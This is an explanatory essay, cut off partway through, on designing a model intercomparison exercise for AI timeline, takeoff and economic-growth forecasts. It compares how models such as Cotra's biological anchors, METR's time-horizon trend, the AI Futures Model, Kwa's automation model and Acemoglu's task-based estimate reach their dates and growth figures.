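# Designing a model intercomparison exercise for AI timelines, takeoff and economic impact

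## What is a model intercomparison exercise, and why would AI forecasting need one?

A model intercomparison exercise is a study in which several teams run their own models under a common protocol and report the same outputs. The protocol specifies which runs to make, which inputs to use, and what to report and in what form. A convener writes it, collects the results and publishes the comparison. Energy economists began working this way at Stanford University in 1976, and climate scientists followed in the 1980s. The practice is now common in medicine. *Guidelines for multi-model comparisons of the impact of infectious disease interventions* (den Boon, Jit and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that counted 115 multi-model comparisons on vaccination alone.

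AI forecasters use models too. Some predict when AI will reach certain abilities, some predict how fast it will progress after that, and some predict how it will affect the economy. Their results differ enormously and nobody can say exactly why, but an intercomparison is one way to find out.

An early climate project named FANGIO is a small example of a model intercomparison. In the 1980s, atmospheric models disagreed badly about how much the Earth would warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide. FANGIO's organizers prescribed one change in sea surface temperature, and modelers ran it through 19 versions of their atmospheric models. Because every model was given the same change, any differences in the results had to come from the models themselves. Most of the differences came from clouds, as Durack, Taylor and colleagues recount in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*. They credit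 such projects with two changes. Modeling groups agreed to follow one experimental design, and they opened their output to outsiders, where before they had mostly analyzed it themselves.

### The models and a few terms

A timeline model forecasts when AI will reach a stated capability. A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI will improve from one stated capability level to another. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, does both, giving dates for the full automation of coding and for AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A growth model describes how labor, capital and ideas produce economic output over time. *GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, is a growth model in which investment in computing leads to automation, which leads to economic growth.

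Many of these models rely on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a company uses four times the computation, and its new software needs half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy relies on this quantity to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do 100 percent. His best guess is that this step needs 10,000 times as much effective compute.

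That 10,000 is a parameter, a number in the equations that a user can change. A structural assumption is a choice built into the equations themselves. *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* (Schivley, Barone and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from power planning, where one modeler retires a plant at the end of its service life and another retires it when it becomes unprofitable. In a growth model, the equivalent might be whether AI can produce research ideas or only goods and services. A scenario is the set of outside conditions assumed for a run, such as a carbon cap or a slowdown in chip supply. The ensemble is the set of all models' results for the same run.

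### From 0.1 to 30 percentage points

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points. By 2035, the lowest and highest forecasts differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

The forecasters were answering different questions, though. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts in one column, headed as annual excess growth. Five of them are enough to show the differences: those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the bank Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the GATE team.

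| Forecast | Listed addition to annual growth, in points | What the figure measures | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined); a tenth of a ten-year total | An upper limit, from AI affecting 4.6 percent of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP, 1.5 percent higher by 2035 | Gradual adoption, as with past technologies |
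| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US labor productivity over ten years | The ten years begin after widespread adoption |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth rate of output | AI automates all work within 20 years |
| *GATE* | 30 | Total growth rate of world output by 2035 | The model's default settings |

The two largest entries are total growth rates, so the added growth they imply is two or three percentage points lower, since economies already grow at about that rate. Erdil, the lead author of the largest estimate, has written that he does not "personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" for the United States over ten years; the model produces that rate under some reasonable settings, but his own timelines are longer.

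Even careful readers make this mistake. AI Frontiers describes Korinek's 18 percent and Acemoglu's 0.71 percent as a 25-fold difference, but the first is an annual rate and the second is a ten-year total. On an annual basis, the gap is about 250-fold, and that still compares output growth with productivity growth.

Differences in definition explain a fair amount of the range among the modest forecasts. The OECD's single result for the United States can be expressed as 0.25 to 0.6 points of total factor productivity or as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity. That factor of about one and a half matters when the rival forecast is 0.7. It is far too small to explain a gap of several hundredfold, so most of the difference between Acemoglu and GATE must come from the inputs or the equations.

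### Inputs or equations

Sometimes a reader can tell whether two forecasts differ because of their inputs or because of their models. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of task-based formula as Acemoglu but read the evidence for each term differently. Their median was 0.68 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07, and this tenfold difference comes from the inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) likewise runs a single model through modest, substantial and extreme paths of AI progress. In the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

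Between teams with different equations the reader is stuck, and a little notation shows why. Write a forecast as f(x), where f stands for the equations and x for the inputs. Two teams have published f₁(x₁) and f₂(x₂). The gap between them splits in two:

f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₁) = [f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂)] + [f₁(x₂) − f₁(x₁)]

The first bracket keeps the inputs fixed and changes the equations. The second keeps the equations fixed and changes the inputs. Both contain f₁(x₂), the first team's model run on the second team's inputs, and that is the number missing from the literature. No amount of rereading will supply it; somebody has to make the run. (Swapping the other way, with f₂(x₁), can give a different split, because an input that barely matters in one model may dominate another. So it is worth making both runs.)

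Acemoglu's formula starts from the share of tasks that AI takes over, while GATE calculates that share from computing power, so the teams would have to agree on a quantity that both models contain before any swap.

Comparisons of electricity models show that a common setup can remove much of the disagreement between models. Schivley and colleagues gave four open-source models of the US power system the same data and settings, and the costs of the resulting systems differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent in the two main scenarios. They argue that much of the difference earlier comparisons attributed to the models came from choices users made when setting them up. An earlier test of four models of the same sector, *Promoting reproducibility and increased collaboration in electric sector capacity expansion models*, traced differences to details as small as how full a battery is at the start of a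 run and how many digits an input has. Electricity is an easy case, though, because all four of Schivley's models minimize the cost of meeting the same demand. AI growth models don't all solve the same problem, so they are unlikely to agree nearly as closely.

### What existing methods can and cannot separate

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. In a literature review, researchers at Epoch AI compiled ten forecasts of transformative or general AI into one table. The entry from the forecasting site Metaculus dates from October 2022. The median dates range from 2039 to beyond the year 3000.

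To make the table, the reviewers had to combine forecasts of different events and fill in missing probabilities. One forecast was for a system that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test. Another was for the year in which engineers could emulate a whole human brain in software, which isn't a forecast of AI's arrival. Where a source gave only a few probabilities, the reviewers fitted a curve to them and read the rest off it. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had given probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100, but they fitted his curve to only the last two.

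The reviewers then averaged the forecasts using weights from their own staff. One colleague gave the most favored model a weight of 0.42, and another gave it 0.83. The explicit models gave a median of 2089 and the forecasts from human judgment gave 2045, but the two groups were averaged by different methods, and the reviewers warned that the choice of method mattered even more than the weights. They also said it was unclear whether the human forecasters distrusted the models' methods (f) or accepted them and used different inputs (x). A review can't settle that because it doesn't include new model runs.

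An expert survey improves on this in one respect, because the researchers ask everybody the same question. Even so, the answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues add that much disagreement remains even when people share definitions, and that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organization, still reach very different conclusions.

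A well-designed survey can at least show at which step people disagree. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even under rapid progress, economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less was about how soon it would arrive. (Karger and colleagues attribute the opposite view to Cunningham.) This narrows down the source of disagreement, but an economist who answers 3.5 percent may be relying on a model, a historical parallel or a hunch, and nobody can rerun that person's reasoning with one assumption changed.

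A pooled forecast, such as the community median on Metaculus, combines many forecasts into one number. *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* cites repeated findings that combined predictions are more accurate than individual models. But the pooled number doesn't show the reasons behind each forecast.

Sarma and colleagues call for independent validation of the influential models, but nobody seems to have run an intercomparison of AI timeline, takeoff or growth models. Searches of the web and preprint archives in December 2026 found no completed exercise, though one may exist unpublished or under another name. The acronym AIMIP is already in use. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares weather and climate models built with AI and has nothing to do with forecasting AI itself.

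### Explaining the disagreement or combining the forecasts

People convene model intercomparison exercises for two reasons that are in tension: to diagnose why the models disagree, and to get a better forecast by combining them.

Energy modelers at Stanford chose early to use model comparisons for diagnosis, an aim reflected in the title of Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982), *Modeling for insights, not numbers*. Decades later, Huntington (2021) judged in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* that the early studies succeeded more often when they gave a believable account of how things worked than when they tried to predict where energy markets would go. Some government analysts afterwards changed their own models' estimates of how strongly energy demand responds to price.

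The best example of the benefits of combining models is the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which from December 2020 had several teams project infections months ahead. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the pooled projection was more reliable than any single model as long as the scenarios' assumptions held. They held for 22 weeks on average, until a new variant of the virus made them out of date.

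Diagnosing models and combining their forecasts require different runs. For diagnosis, a convener wants every team to use the same inputs, including extreme ones that no team believes, because those show most clearly how each model's equations behave. Averaging those runs would produce a forecast that nobody holds. For a combined forecast, the convener wants each team's best guess, based on inputs the team chose. Harmonizing those inputs would remove real uncertainty and make the pooled range too narrow. The choice of teams also depends on the aim, since an eccentric model with a poor record is valuable for diagnosis but unhelpful in an average.

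An exercise that aims to produce one number also attracts a different kind of criticism. The US government ran three climate-economy models on standard scenarios to obtain a single value for the social cost of carbon, the damage from an extra ton of emissions. Huntington contrasts this with earlier comparisons and notes that considerable controversy followed over whether such models should be used to produce such a figure at all.

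For AI, diagnosis looks like the better place to start. The COVID modelers could check their projections against case counts within weeks, but a forecast of growth in 2035 can't be properly tested until then. Den Boon and colleagues also advise against a summary figure unless all the models' results support the same policy, and the AI forecasts are far from meeting that condition. A finance ministry that averaged the forecasts of 0.07 and 30 percentage points would plan for about 15 points of extra growth a year, which is far from both forecasts.

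## How do the capability and takeoff models arrive at a date?

Most models that predict a date for advanced AI project the growth of some quantity, such as effective compute, to estimate when it will cross a threshold. Modelers disagree about which quantity to use, where to put the threshold, and how much AI will speed up its own development before reaching it. That speedup affects the date and, even more, the speed of takeoff.

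### The brain as a yardstick

Early forecasters took their threshold from the human brain. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations a brain performs per second to predict human-level AI for 2010. In 1999, he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra, in her 2020 report on biological anchors, estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train a system comparable to a brain.

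Her calculation needs three inputs. Q is the number of FLOP that such a system would require with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra gave it a probability distribution, and left some probability for the case that no amount of computation would be enough. S(t) is the efficiency gained from better algorithms since 2020. C(t) is the size of the largest training run in year t, which grows as chips improve and companies spend more. The system arrives in the first year when

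C(t) × S(t) ≥ Q

The left side is effective compute. Repeating the calculation across the distribution of Q gives a probability for each year. Cotra's median was 2050.

Q is the most subjective input, but its effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute grows. An error of a factor of 1,000 in Q moves the date by ten years if effective compute doubles every year, but by only three years if it grows tenfold a year.

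### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes AI's contribution to AI research, which Cotra's calculation leaves out. Davidson kept a training requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, with a median of 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. He set the requirement for AI that can readily do 20 percent of those tasks lower by a factor of 10,000. He then interpolated between the two requirements, so that each level of effective compute corresponds to a share of tasks that AI can do.

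Each step of the simulation starts from the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of tasks AI can do. AI then adds to the work of human researchers on chips and algorithms. Their combined effort, along with rising investment, improves both, though each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Better chips and algorithms raise effective compute, and the next step begins. In Davidson's simulations this feedback cut the time from 20 to 100 percent by a factor of about 2.5. With his settings at the time, the model gave 2040 for AI that can do everything. (GATE sets its training requirement in the same way.)

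The length of takeoff depends on the size of the gap in effective compute and how fast effective compute grows. A 10,000-fold increase takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth a year and two years at hundredfold growth. Davidson expected growth to be more than fivefold and thought hundredfold was possible. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, he gave about a 50 percent chance that takeoff would last less than three years and about a 25 percent chance that it would last less than one.

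The estimate of a 10,000-fold gap in training computation reflects how unevenly AI performs across tasks. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and by a common rule for scaling up language models, a model three times larger needs about ten times the training computation. If chimpanzees couldn't do a fifth of human cognitive work, the gap might therefore be as small as tenfold. But compared with people, AI is much better at some tasks than at others, because some tasks have plentiful data or answers that are easy to check. Davidson noted that language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training computation than others, and tasks across the economy vary more than benchmarks do.

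The upper requirement affects the speed of takeoff as well as its date. When Davidson lowered it from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, his probability of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25 to about 40 percent. Two teams that disagree about when AI arrives will therefore often disagree about how fast it improves afterwards, even if they use the same equations.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

By 2025, forecasters could extrapolate a direct measurement of what AI systems do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length.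 METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve of this form to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and b determines how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

The average doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day of somebody's job, because METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can grade, and the people it times come to them with little context, like new hires.

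*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's 2025 summary of its first results, estimated that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. It extrapolated that within five years AI agents would do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. The trend has since steepened. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

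To turn this into a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon H and calculates

date = today + d × log₂(H / h)

where d is the doubling time. Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, they end in autumn 2028. At seven months each, they end in mid-2030.

Errors in h matter less than errors in d. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast date by a little over four months at the current pace.

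A more serious worry is that equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

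Short-range forecasts from this trend have held up reasonably well. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. After a new model reached about 12 hours in February (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her January forecasts much too conservative. But the 27-hour horizon measured in November is close to her original median, although METR used different tasks to measure it.

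### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The trend doesn't show which horizon would be enough to automate AI research, or what happens to the trend once AI begins to do that research. The AI Futures Project's model addresses both questions. It has 33 parameters and runs many simulations, drawing the parameter values for each from the forecaster's ranges.

Stage one ends with the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In the original version, the forecaster guesses what time horizon this requires, and the model converts that horizon into effective compute. The model also takes projections of compute and research staff as inputs. Growth in these may slow, which would delay the milestone, but coding automation brings it closer by speeding up the research that improves software.

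The date also depends on whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. The forecasters argue that they should, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Suppose the first doubling takes one unit of progress in effective compute (measured on a logarithmic scale), and each later doubling takes g times as much as the one before. Ten doublings then take 10 units if g is 1, 6.5 if g is 0.9, and 15.9 if g is 1.1. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that varying g alone, which he calls the doubling difficulty growth factor, could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049.

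Stage two runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human AI researchers obsolete. The length of this stage depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, or if its taste improves quickly. A shortage of computing power for experiments lengthens the stage, because faster coding helps little when experiments are delayed.

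In stage three, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. It gets better at finding ideas for improving software, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. If its research taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise the acceleration fades, and further progress depends on more computing power. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in 2025, 26 percent of simulations went from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year.

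The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment. Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought dates forward again, with his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

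### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other ways of setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.

They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one, the speedup beyond working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

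An advantage of this method is that the date depends little on the target uplift. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the uplift the full model implies in the median case, adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters much more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives spring 2029, and 4 gives autumn 2027.

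In the full model, the forecaster specifies today's uplift and its doubling time, and these determine how coding automation rises with effective compute. The model then calculates when AI can do the full range of coding tasks.

The revenue anchor works more like the time horizon. Lifland and colleagues fitted a curve to the leading AI developer's annual revenue as its models improved, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Each forecaster weights the three anchors and combines their results. Kokotajlo's results from the three were nearly identical.

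These forecasts were out of date in less than three months. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

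The forecasters kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated path without a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. The remaining paths gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. When the forecasters also required only a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date moved later, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027. All the forecasters now expect this milestone during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

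Filtering corrects a model's parameters but not its equations. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may also need new equations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but didn't reach a strong conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check the new evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa designed his model in February 2026 as a simpler alternative. It leaves out the time horizon and research taste, and its main result is the date at which AI automates 99 percent of AI research and development. Two equations do the work:

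S′(t) = [L(t) / (1 − f(t))]^α × C(t)^ζ × S(t)^(1 − β)

f(t) = σ( v × [log(C(t) × S(t)) − log E] )

S is software efficiency, and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human research labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labor and compute contribute to research, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find.

The second equation relates the automated share to effective compute, C × S. In it, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation beyond that point. For the automated share to rise from 50 to 73 percent, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v).

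The term L/(1 − f) contains the speedup from automation. If AI does half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and each remaining task gets twice the labor. At 90 percent automation each remaining task gets 10 times the labor, and at 99 percent it gets 100 times. This is Amdahl's law from computer science, by which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole job. Kwa assumes that the tasks AI does never delay the work.

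A hundredfold increase in labor per task makes software improve only about 2.5 times as fast when α is about 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, because 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5.

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Automated share f in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further software gains, β | 0.3 to 1 |
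| Labor's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labor and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Human labor, L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10 percent a year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029; growth then slows from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Effective compute initially grows 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year. If f starts at 0.375 and 1/v is 2.85, both mid-range values, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold for f to reach 99 percent. At a steady 13-fold a year, that would happen in autumn 2031. The simulated median is later because compute growth slows and software gets harder to improve, and automation only partly offsets this. Kwa's note gives the median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

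The result depends most on how slowly automation rises with effective compute (1/v) and how difficult software gains are (β). Going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 240-million-fold increase if it is 4.2. Even so, Kwa found that 1/v had to exceed 3.6 to push the median into 2036, and that a β of 0.9 pushed it only to 2034. Labor's share matters little because labor and compute both grow fast.

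Kwa meant several assumptions in his model to be conservative: AI never automates all research, abundant work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another, and successive gains in capability don't get easier. Another assumption, that enough compute can make up for any shortage of labor, is not conservative. He concludes that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 in any reasonable model, unless progress hits a wall or people slow it on purpose. That is a strong conclusion to draw from about 15 hours of work and parameters he describes as basically educated guesses. He also thinks the model probably can't be tested against past data, because AI did so little research before 2025.

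METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a 1.7-fold speedup, is higher than those guesses imply. In Kwa's equation, automation speeds up software progress by a factor of [1/(1 − f)]^α, where f is the automated share. Even with α at the top of his range, 0.35, a 1.7-fold speedup requires f to be about 0.78, whereas he guessed 0.25 to 0.5 in January. Either the automated share rose very quickly in 2026, at least at Anthropic, or extra labor helps more than he assumed.

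### Takeoff after full automation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives no calendar date. It starts on the day a company fully automates its AI research and estimates how much progress follows within a year. The model assumes that, on that day, AI systems can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

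Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant, so all progress comes from software. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they improve the software further. The time T that software takes to double changes from one doubling to the next:

T(next) = T × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter r is the return to research, or roughly how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, while an r below 1 means progress slows. The parameter p reflects how much researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With p at 0.3, for example, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 3 percent shorter than the last. Davidson and Houlden also lower r a little after every doubling, until it reaches zero at an assumed limit to software efficiency.

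The model samples r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and places the limit 6 to 16 factors of ten away. It samples the initial speedup of software progress from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The median speedup would cut the doubling time from three months to about 11 days. The speedup range is based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose direct estimates for overall AI progress ran from 2-fold to 20-fold.

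The simulations gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would occur in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means the recent annual gain from compute and software together. Forethought attributes half of that gain to software, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and ten years requires twenty times.

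These results closely follow the assumed distribution of the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which by itself puts 60 percent above a sixfold speedup and 17 percent above a twentyfold one. The simulated figures were 57 and 18 percent before rounding. The feedback loop and the limit change individual runs, but their effects nearly cancel across all runs. A critic who wants to change the headline numbers should therefore examine the initial speedup first.

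Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to a different assumption, that research labor can be measured as a single quantity. In models that do this, enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, the returns on both must exceed 1. The tasks AI can't do limit progress if only efficiency improves, while improving only capability spreads the same compute over more and more tasks.

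Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate a return on capability of 3.45, and takes a return on efficiency of 1.07 from earlier research. The ranges are wide, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Better measurement of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which is one of the main things that slow takeoff in the AI Futures Model.

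Models differ in which quantities they take as inputs and which they calculate. For example, the growth of compute is an input to Kwa's model and partly a result in Davidson's 2023 model, where it depends on research and investment.

| Model | Takes as given | Calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Training requirement; trends in algorithms, chips and spending | Probability of arrival by each year |
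| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Training requirement; the 10,000-fold gap; returns to research; how investment responds | Growth of effective compute; dates for 20 and 100 percent of cognitive tasks, and the time between them |
| METR's trend | Measured horizons; constant doubling time; a target horizon | Date at which AI reaches the target |
| AI Futures Model | Compute and staff projections; an anchor (horizon, uplift or revenue); growth of research taste | Dates from the Automated Coder to superintelligence |
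| Kwa's model (2026) | Compute and staff projections; today's automated share; speed of automation; returns to research | Automated share over time; date of 99 percent automation |
| Davidson and Houlden's model (2025) | Full automation of AI research; constant compute; initial speedup; returns to research; limit of software | Years of AI progress that fit into one year |
| Tadepalli's model (2026) | Constant compute and staff; returns on capability and efficiency | Whether software progress keeps accelerating |

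## How do the economic models turn AI progress into growth and employment?

Timeline and takeoff models produce a date or a level of capability. To estimate output, wages and jobs from that, an economist has to decide how much of the economy's work AI takes over, how much cheaper that work becomes, and how much the remaining work limits total output.

Growth models also differ in where AI's capability comes from. Some take it as an input, so a convener can supply any path, including one from a timeline model. Others calculate it from research or investment. These models can show how a richer economy speeds up AI, but they can't use another team's capability path unless the modelers switch off that calculation.

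### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* comes down to one multiplication:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Under Hulten's theorem, when an activity gets cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by the percentage saving times that activity's share of total spending. If tasks that make up a tenth of spending become 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 2 percent.

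Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks and his ten-year limit of 0.71 percent together imply an average saving of about 15.4 percent:

0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071

The paper has more than one version. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites the May 2024 working paper for a gain of less than 0.1 points a year, which is consistent with the ten-year figure. Korinek and colleagues cite a 2025 version.

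The share of tasks affected combines what AI can do with how often people use it. Korinek and colleagues separate the two:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ s × m × d × a

Here s is labor's share of income, m is the fraction of workers' tasks that AI can affect, d is the fraction of occasions on which people use AI for those tasks, and a is the logarithmic productivity gain on each such occasion. In the middle scenario for 2030, the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percent.

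GDP in that scenario is 8.3 percent higher than without AI. Most of the increase comes from firms investing more in response to AI, which leaves the capital stock 13.8 percent larger. Since capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, this adds about 5 percentage points to GDP. Comparing a productivity forecast with a GDP forecast therefore requires knowing how much extra investment the GDP forecast includes.

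The multiplication is an approximation for small changes, but it also works well for large ones. With the inputs from Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, it gives about 14 percent, compared with 13.4 percent from their full model. It can't show who gains, because it gives the same result whether AI replaces a worker or helps one.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, study what happens when machines become extremely good at some tasks while people still have to do the others. They write output as

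Y = [ Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Yᵢ is the amount done of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes, so even if machines did unlimited amounts of every task but one, output would only equal the amount done of that one task. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

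Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of US GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. They prefer a σ of 0.3, while Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. GATE's default is −0.65 on a different scale, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). This equals a σ of 0.61 under the definition of that scale in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023).

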